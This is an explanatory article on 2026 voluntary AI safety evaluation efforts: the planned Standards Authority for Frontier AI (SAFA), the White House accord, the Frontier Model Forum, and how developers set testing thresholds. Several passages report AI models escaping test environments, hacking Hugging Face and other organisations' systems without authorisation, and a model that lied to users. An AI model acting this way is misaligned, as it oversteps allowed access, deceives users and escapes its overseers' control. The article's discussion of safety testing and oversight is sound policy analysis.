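# Voluntary industry standards for AI safety evaluation, and what happens when large developers stay out

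## What a shared safety evaluation programme is

In a shared safety evaluation programme, several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence accept common criteria for testing whether their models are dangerous, and a way of checking that each company follows them. The companies are usually direct competitors. Governments have encouraged some of these programmes and stayed out of others, and the law generally doesn't require companies to join.

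In September 2026, three of the largest developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were setting up a shared safety evaluation programme, according to reports collected in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They planned a self-regulatory body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would write standards for testing models before release. Meta, which also trains large models, was not among them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta's view was that each company should answer for the safety of its own products, according to *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026). If SAFA opens as planned and Meta stays out, the three developers' models will go through common tests before release, while Meta will choose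 the tests for its own models. Meta's tests may be better or worse than the common ones, and outsiders will have trouble telling which.

### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a developer is a company that trains such models. It is hard to define exactly which models count as frontier. *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum* reproduces the definition that the founders of the Forum, an industry body for AI safety, announced in 2023: large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model, because none can be more capable than the most advanced one.

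Lawmakers have tended to set thresholds by how much computation goes into training a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main ones. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. Ansari objects that a developer can also increase capability after training, by letting the model compute for longer on each question. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train into one model might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that computes for longer when used, which would put the second model at a tenth of the EU threshold.

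A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something that could cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts these tests by purpose. In a maximal capability evaluation, testers use a model that doesn't yet have guardrails, adding training and tools if needed, to find the most harmful things it can do. In a safeguard evaluation, they try to get past the model's guardrails. In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a risky task with the model's help, while a control group attempts it with ordinary resources such as web search. The difference between the groups' results estimates how much the model adds.

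In an invented example, the control group completes 20% of the steps in a hazardous laboratory protocol and the group with the model completes 35%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. Whether that is acceptable depends on the capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards. The developer would have to add them if the threshold were 10 points, but not if it were 20. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biology, with initial guidance on the evidence a developer should use to decide whether a model has reached it.

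Reliability is how consistently a model or safeguard behaves as intended across repeated tries and varied conditions. If a safeguard blocks a dangerous request 99 times out of 100 and each try is independent, someone who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The same safeguard would pass a common kind of test that allows only one try per question.

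A member is a developer that has accepted a programme's criteria, and a non-participant is one that could have but has not. Both terms apply to a particular programme. Google is helping to plan SAFA, but neither Google nor Meta had signed the Paris call for AI safety and security when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed the signatories. Six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed, and the companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models.

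Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that a programme's members account for. It depends on what is counted, so organisers can truthfully quote different figures for the same programme. If four developers have one frontier model each and three of them are members, coverage by models is 75%. If the fourth developer's model handles 40% of all use, coverage by use is 60%, and if that developer also owns half the computing power, coverage by computing power is 50%.

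### Two meanings of "sanctioned"

People often describe a programme as "sanctioned", which can mean two things. It can mean that a public authority has endorsed or authorised the programme, or that the programme can impose penalties on members who break its rules, from bad publicity to expulsion or a fine. A programme can have official approval, penalties, both or neither.

| | Penalties for members that break the rules | No formal penalties |
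|---|---|---|
| Officially approved | FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, which can fine or expel members and works under a federal regulator | The White House accord of September 2026, which the President signed and no court can enforce |
| Not officially approved | The binding contract that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in autumn 2026 to test each other's models, if they conclude it: a company could sue over a breach | The Frontier Model Forum's published guidance on testing |

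The contract in the lower left cell comes from *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm Fladgate. SAFA's place is still open. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, which would have put SAFA in the top row, but now plan to go ahead without it. SAFA's column is unknown because nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have.

A president's signature on an accord signals approval, though it is often mistaken for enforcement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump described the accord as "morally binding", which is also a statement of approval. A member that ignores the accord may well be embarrassed, but the accord contains no fine and no procedure for expelling anyone.

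### Why competitors would agree, and why each has a reason to defect

Common criteria make results comparable. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy says that current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology", so when two developers each announce that their model passed, a customer or a government cannot use those results to rank the models. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes its findings can also look more dangerous than a rival that does little testing.

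Common criteria also reduce the pressure to cut testing short. A developer that delays a release by six weeks loses little if its rivals wait too, but may lose many customers if they do not. A rule that binds everyone reduces this risk, and a large company outside the rule raises it again for those inside.

AI developers also partly share a reputation. If one company's model causes a serious accident, customers may draw back from all such models and legislators may write rules for the whole industry. This gives each company a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to leave the work to the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are four developers. Each new model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident if its developer skips the tests and a 1% chance if it runs them. Any accident costs each developer 100, whoever caused it. The tests cost 10.

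A developer deciding alone skips the tests because they cost it 10 and save it only 4 (four percentage points of 100). But its testing would also save each of the other three developers 4, bringing the total saving across the industry to 16. If all four test, each saves 16 and pays 10. The table shows each developer's gain compared with nobody testing.

| Developers that test | Gain for each that tests | Gain for each that does not |
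|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |

All four companies do better with the agreement than without it. But each would do better still by dropping out while the other three carried on, gaining 12 instead of 6. It would then be a free rider, a company that benefits from others' restraint without bearing the cost. The remaining three would still gain slightly. If a second company left, the last two would pay more than they got back and have no commercial reason to continue.

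According to Fladgate, Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, which in effect denies one of the assumptions. In the example, he would be right if the company at fault lost much more than the bystanders did. Once its own loss from an accident passed 250, the tests would pay for themselves (4% of 250 is 10) and nobody would need an agreement. A good part of the dispute is therefore over the factual question of how much of an accident's cost falls on the company that caused it.

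The events of September 2026 offer some evidence but do not settle the question. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users in internal testing, although no shared programme obliged it to. That supports Zuckerberg's position. But OpenAI made the decision while the whole industry was under scrutiny, one day before a White House meeting on the subject, so it is a poor guide to what a developer would do under less pressure. Against his position, the best-known incidents of that season were OpenAI's, yet its rivals also faced the political consequences. Those rivals had by then disclosed failures of their own, however, so they bore some of the responsibility.

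The example also includes only the developers' own losses from accidents, but people outside the industry would bear much of the harm. Companies can therefore agree on the amount of testing that is best for them as a group and still test too little.

### From the first pledges to the accord

The present arrangements grew up in about three years.

- July and September 2023: seven AI companies, and then eight more, gave the White House voluntary commitments that included testing models before release. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the second group.
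- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum; Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) gives the joint announcement.
- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks.
- July 2025: the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which a company may sign as a way of showing that it complies with the AI Act.
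- July 2026: OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported.
- September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments. On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
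- 29 September 2026: six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described.
- 3 December 2026: the six agreed on first deadlines for carrying it out, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

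The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by its member companies, has been active for most of this period. The Forum's *Membership* lists six of them: the four founders and two later members, Amazon and Meta. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge the risks, publish its guidelines for evaluating them, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. Finally, it must help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. None of these criteria requires a model to pass a test.

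The Forum mostly produces guidance, in issue briefs and technical reports on how to test and where to set thresholds. It also manages a research fund of about $12 million, which paid for a widely used test of virology knowledge. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Its budget is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Meta is a member, even though Zuckerberg later opposed common standards. A company can therefore belong to a body that writes advice and still refuse to join one that would write rules. The Forum's membership only partly overlaps with the accord's signatories. Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord but are not among the Forum's six members. Microsoft and Amazon are members, but Microsoft's head and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting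 and did not sign.

### The working parts

Any programme of this kind needs criteria that state which models to test, what to test them for, how to test them, and what result counts as a failure. The accord does not yet set such criteria. It specifies no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed, and leaves the signatories to develop standards in regular meetings.

Someone then has to check that members did what they promised. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Legal permission is a separate problem, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and an agreement to hold back products until they pass a test is close to the kind it forbids. Andrew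 Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation.

Penalties must outweigh what a member gains by cheating. In the example of the four developers, a company that quietly skips the tests saves 10 and loses 4, so an expected penalty below 6 will not deter it. Membership determines how much of the industry the programme's other parts cover. In the same example, members still benefit from the agreement when one developer stays out, but not when two do.

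## What the leading American developers have agreed

At the start of December 2026, six American companies were beginning to carry out the White House accord. Three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also still designing SAFA. The accord is a signed text that now has some dates attached. Nearly all public information about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet.

### What the signatories promised

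The accord fills one page, with a second for signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and then sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Each company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
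2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses from outside whether they are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also has to see that the company fixes what they find.

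The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They say that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they are committed to the controls and audits whether or not anyone requires them.

The wording on hacking followed recent cases of models escaping from test environments. In four of Anthropic's cases, Claude models reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino.

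The external auditor assesses the company's controls directly and its models only indirectly. The auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose two companies give their models the same hacking tasks. The first holds back any model that completes at least 60% of them, and the second any model that completes at least 20%. If each trains a model that completes 40%, only the first company releases its model, yet both auditors can truthfully report that the controls worked as intended. Until the regular meetings produce a common threshold, a clean audit will mean something different at each company.

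The four layers are standard practice elsewhere. The National Law Review compares them to the way banks, public companies and healthcare firms manage risk, on the principle that management should not be the only judge of its own controls. But a company's financial auditor works to accounting standards that somebody else wrote. The accord has no equivalent yet. As the National Law Review points out, it also leaves out:

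- the names of any auditors, their qualifications and what would make them independent;
- methods for testing models;
- any duty to publish audit results;
- a federal agency to supervise compliance;
- penalties.

It also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, beyond making sure that the company fixes it. No clause requires the company to delay a release until it has fixed the problem.

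### Who drafted it and who signed

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, so later statements list SpaceX instead. President Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon sent leading figures to the meeting but did not sign.

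Zuckerberg, who had opposed industry-wide coordination on safety standards, was apparently the pledge's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to the previous week's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent a draft to other executives, whom Huang helped win over. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Politico had confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. All these sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but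 two newsrooms reported much the same account.

In mid-August, Zuckerberg called Trump to raise concerns about a national AI regulator, according to a Politico report described in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). The White House was then considering two models, an oversight body funded by the AI companies it would oversee and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Constantin sees a pattern in which proposals for binding review become proposals for voluntary review after contact from industry.

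The accord fits that pattern, though the sequence alone doesn't show that Zuckerberg's lobbying caused the change. Trump already opposed new rules for AI. According to the Associated Press, he said on the day of the signing, "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology. The opening principle, that each company answers for its own technology, is also Meta's long-held position. Still, Zuckerberg's draft commits Meta to let an outside auditor examine its controls, which is more than a company would concede if it only wanted to avoid oversight.

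### The first deadlines

The accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. Trump spoke of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". In early October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force soon told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

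On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on dates. The table shows the commitments Stan lists from the White House statement.

| Date | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the audit must start and finish |
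| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When all the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the standards are, and whether they match from company to company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to check that the company is keeping to the accord | What follows if the committee doesn't meet, or finds a breach |

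The last commitment is weaker than the others. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, in the wording that CNA quotes.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. A company has to hire its auditor up to a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to work with. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, probably without an external audit to read, since no audit has to be finished by then. A signatory could meet every deadline and reach February 2027 without any outsider having finished examining its controls. The signatories also have no deadline for agreeing on common standards.

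Even so, the deadlines improve on the September text. Without a deadline, a company that has promised to work with an auditor can always say that it still plans to. On 1 January the task force can ask each company whether it has hired one, and anyone can see whether the company has announced a roadmap.

### Praise and criticism of the accord

Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. The Associated Press noted, however, that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form, or had previously committed to them. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened at a company that had been promising for three years to test its models, so another such promise adds little by itself. The accord may add more at companies that had promised less, and through the audits and board committees, if these turn out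 to have any power.

Its supporters mostly like its flexibility. The libertarian Cato Institute approves of it because developers can choose their auditors without government licensing, and because audits look for faults in a company's process before they cause harm. It adds that after an accident, audit records would help a court tell whether a company was reckless or honestly missed a risk. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have working controls, and to have outsiders test them, may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model. Both points are reasonable given how quickly the models change.

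The freedom that Cato likes is also the main worry about the audits. A company that hires and pays its own auditor can replace one that it finds too strict. Since nobody has to publish the results, the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. The National Law Review concludes that the credibility of such audits depends on what they cover and on safeguards for the auditor's independence. Developers can offer some of these safeguards without waiting for the accord. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" at Anthropic, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced.

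Other critics object to self-policing itself. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the consequences of incidents like the recent hacks would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. Pascal's objection is harder for the accord's supporters to answer, because better audits would help a company avoid accidents that are expensive for it but would give it no new reason to care about harm to other people.

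Trump answered that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Cato thinks the commission could punish a developer for breaking its public promises. The agencies Trump listed mostly act after something has gone wrong, so his answer does little to address Jia's concern.

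A better defence is that the accord is a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and the line about codification leaves room for a law. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse and Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Johnson said that technological change had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete. At least one signatory has gone further towards a law. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. But the codification line obliges nobody to support such a law, and with the President opposed, efforts could easily go no further than the accord for some time.

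Cato has other objections. A developer that becomes important next year won't have made any commitments. Smaller companies had no say in the accord, although courts may one day treat it as the industry's standard of care and hold them to it. Cato also worries that the text leaves the government's power undefined. It doesn't settle who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action. An administration could use this vagueness to punish a developer it dislikes, for instance through export controls, which Cato notes the government has already used against Anthropic's models. So a signatory that keeps its commitments may be more exposed than it would be if the accord clearly listed the penalties.

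### SAFA, from proposal to plan

SAFA began with a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He wanted an American standards body to test the most powerful systems before their public release, either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Industry would provide most of the money, and The Straits Times quoted him as saying that it would have to be "substantial" to attract good technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that talks between the three companies grew out of this proposal and were under way before the alarm of early September. This is evidence against the suspicion that the companies invented the plan to get through a difficult September, although the events of that month surely sped it up.

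The White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry, as the three companies wanted, and drafted an executive order. Stan reported that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The fullest summary of what happened next is a Chinese article by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays a report by The Information, a technology news site. According to the article, the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government intervened further.

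So the three companies went ahead alone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), published on 24 September, described a body without government oversight that its founders hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI has publicly confirmed the joint work but not the details. An unconfirmed claim has since circulated online that SAFA is already open and has published its protocols, but the September reports describe it as still looking for a chief executive.

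As 李 sets out the plan, SAFA would have four jobs:

- to support testing of models by third parties before release;
- to write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- to spell out how each company should fulfil the voluntary safety commitments it has already made;
- to certify independent auditors and auditing organisations.

The third job may matter a good deal. Developers have made many general promises, such as to test for dangerous capabilities "before release", and each has decided for itself what counts as keeping them. If SAFA wrote down which tests a developer had to run and how long before release, outsiders could tell when a developer had broken a promise.

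The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The federal government already does some of this work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted tests beyond those it runs. ETV Bharat mentions similar doubts in the industry about CAISI's technical expertise and funding. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work or how much they would overlap.

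CAISI's standing within the government was uncertain as well. It had no role in an executive order on AI in June, and the Commerce Department declined to explain why, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Axios also quoted an argument that the government needs a stronger CAISI so it can evaluate models itself, because the leading developers have good reasons to raise alarms but also profit from advertising how capable their models are. SAFA would only partly meet this need. It might have better equipment and staff than CAISI, but the companies that sell the models would found it and probably be its main funders.

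The choice of leaders will affect how independent SAFA is. Candidates for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The possible scientific advisers under discussion were Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not yet formally approached all of these people. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and many of those who do, like Christiano, have ties to a developer.

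The other large gap is scope. According to 李, the planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or the many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and its standards could later cover these developers if their models reached the threshold. But a private body cannot impose its standards on a company that never joined, and the planners had not settled the membership rules or SAFA's enforcement powers.

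### Praise and criticism of SAFA

The case for SAFA is largely the one Hassabis made in July, that testing has to change as fast as the models do and that a body with industry money could afford the people and computing power. The other two companies support the general idea. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called on the government to establish formal standards and a regulatory body, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at the UN Security Council and asked for national and international standards.

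Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, made the sharpest attack, accusing the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails. The dispute, in the blog post that The Straits Times quoted, is over who should write the rules, who should have a say in them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Some people in the industry share the concern and fear that SAFA's standards could keep out developers of open models in particular.

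The planners' decision to start without these developers partly addresses this, since a company that isn't evaluated has no immediate costs. It doesn't address Gomez's main point, which is that the founders will write the first standards while their competitors are absent, and those who join later will find the rules already made. The common tests will also miss the absent competitors' models, some of which may be just as dangerous. An open process for writing the standards would deal with both problems better than an exemption does, but none of the reports describes one.

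Huang called the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "not grounded on science", and anyone who agrees with him will see less need for a new body. The escapes from test environments are still some reason to want one, because they show that developers' own precautions have failed in ways that outside testing might have caught. They don't show that AI threatens humanity.

Other critics think SAFA is too weak. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reported. The companies can reply that they first asked for federal oversight and the White House told them to agree among themselves. That is a fair answer to the charge that they set out to avoid government, but it doesn't make self-regulation any stronger. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk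 by creating a new organisation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already helped to found the Forum in 2023. To be more than another organisation of the same kind, SAFA would need something the Forum lacks, such as the power to tell a member that its model has failed.

### The accord and SAFA compared

| | The accord | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No common criteria yet; each company is to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Common standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, still to come |
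| Checks | An internal team, an auditor that the company hires, and a board committee | Third-party tests and certified auditors; possibly SAFA's own tests |
| Penalties | None | Not set out |
| Official role | The President signed it and a federal task force follows its progress, but no agency supervises compliance | No government oversight; relationship with CAISI undecided |
| Membership | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the planners; rules for others undecided |

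The two arrangements could complement each other. The accord requires six companies to hire auditors but provides no way to tell good auditors from bad ones, and SAFA plans to certify auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could then use certified auditors to keep their promise to the White House, and customers might ask why Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX did not use them.

All six companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but SAFA may not open until 2027. The first auditors will therefore probably start without certification or common standards. By the time SAFA can provide these, the companies may be used to the auditors they have.

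## How common evaluation criteria are written

The accord's signatories have promised to develop common standards, and SAFA's planners intend to write some, but neither group has published any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own criteria, and comparing these gives a fair idea of what members of a shared programme would have to agree on.

### From a feared harm to a pass mark

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, test the same model in good faith. Both fear that somebody will use it to make a weapon, and both want a test that the model can pass or fail. They can still make different choices at every step of the evaluation.

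Whoever writes common criteria has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risk, and its examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Suppose a model could help somebody release a toxin that kills 5,000 people. A developer using OpenAI's definition would have to test for this, but one using Anthropic's could reasonably leave it out.

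Next they describe who would cause the harm, how, with what resources, and where such people now get stuck. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from ideation to release, and tests whether a model gives useful information at each. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. If Alder thinks would-be attackers mostly lack knowledge and Birch thinks they mostly lack skill at the bench, Alder will consider a model that explains laboratory procedures well dangerous, while Birch will worry about it much less.

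The capability threshold has to specify whom the model helps, how much, and compared with what. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both set the threshold at 10 percentage points of uplift. Novices complete 20% of a hazardous protocol with web search, 30% with the best AI models of 2023, and 38% with either developer's new model. Alder compares its model with web search, finds 18 points of uplift, and adds safeguards. Birch compares its model with the 2023 models, finds 8 points, and adds none. A moving baseline is worse. If Birch compared each model only with the previous one, five successive models could add 8 points each, or 40 in total, without any of them crossing the threshold.

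Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so testers choose tasks that stand in for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have been trained on those flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. A developer that attributed the first score to memorization and did no further testing could honestly have judged the model less dangerous.

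How hard the testers try matters as much as the task. A model that solves a task on 5% of its attempts will almost certainly fail if Birch allows one attempt, but has a 64% chance of at least one success if Alder allows 20. OpenAI's rule is to test with the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may find better methods later.

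Developers don't always try hard to bring out a model's full abilities when they test it. In the update log for its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests before October 2024 had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, although it thought a serious underestimate unlikely. A common criterion could set the required effort as a number of attempts or hours of expert time. It could also compare testers' results with those of outsiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an internal system for finding ways round its weapons filters. The goal was to match the combined results of the hundreds of people in its public bounty programme, and the company says it met that goal in October.

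After a model is scored, someone has to decide whether it passes. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but a group of its leaders then weighs all the evidence. Google sets "alert thresholds" low enough that a model should reach them before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches one but Google judges that the danger is still distant, it may change the threshold. Under a rule like this, if the threshold is 50% and a model scores 55%, one developer may add safeguards while another consults experts and raises the threshold to 65%. The second developer may well be right, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it raised the threshold for good reason or for convenience. A common criterion should at least fix the pass mark before anyone sees the score.

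Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model completes 12 of 20 tasks, its score is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate is about 39% to 78%. If the threshold is 70%, Birch can correctly report that the model scored below it, while Alder can correctly report that the model's long-run rate may be above it. The criterion therefore has to specify whether the threshold applies to the score or to the upper end of the interval.

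OpenAI took Alder's approach with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest level. It paused any work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was at that level. If it had waited to be sure, it would have taken these precautions more than three weeks later. Anthropic faced a similar problem in February with its threshold for automating AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that such decisions were becoming more subjective than it would like.

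Finally, results go out of date. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges (staged hacking exercises) rose from 27% for a model from August 2025 to 76% for one from November 2025. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, so it caught this rise, which a rule requiring tests only at fixed intervals might have missed. To avoid rushed work, Anthropic lengthened its interval between tests from three months to six in 2024.

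Rules for updates to an existing model are harder to write. Google retests when a new version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Applying that rule takes judgement. Alder may retest after giving a model a new tool that Birch might consider minor. The tests also change. By 22 September, within weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) had updated some of its alignment tests for the model and added the new results to the model's safety report.

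### Three companies' thresholds for biology

All three companies have published thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons within reach of non-specialists | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
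| Other level | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself without human help | The model replaces rare experts, so that a well-resourced team could make a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | A lower, "tracked" level, for significant but not severe harm |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 (for "High") | The best AI models of 2023 (for new weapons) | No generative AI |
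| What follows | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | At least its current protections, extended to more uses at the second level | Safeguards that bring the risk to an acceptable level before outside release, with a formal safety case at the main level |

The companies still have to judge how much help is "meaningful" or "significant", even though they look close to agreement in the top row. Anthropic states that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine this. It also accepts that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. In the long run, it would like third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

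The other levels differ more. A model might be little use to novices but let a programme with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs design a new pathogen. It would cross Anthropic's second threshold and probably OpenAI's Critical one, but it might not cross Google's, because that threshold concerns people with fewer resources. If OpenAI and Anthropic both judged that the model had crossed their thresholds, OpenAI would stop development, while Anthropic would extend its existing protections.

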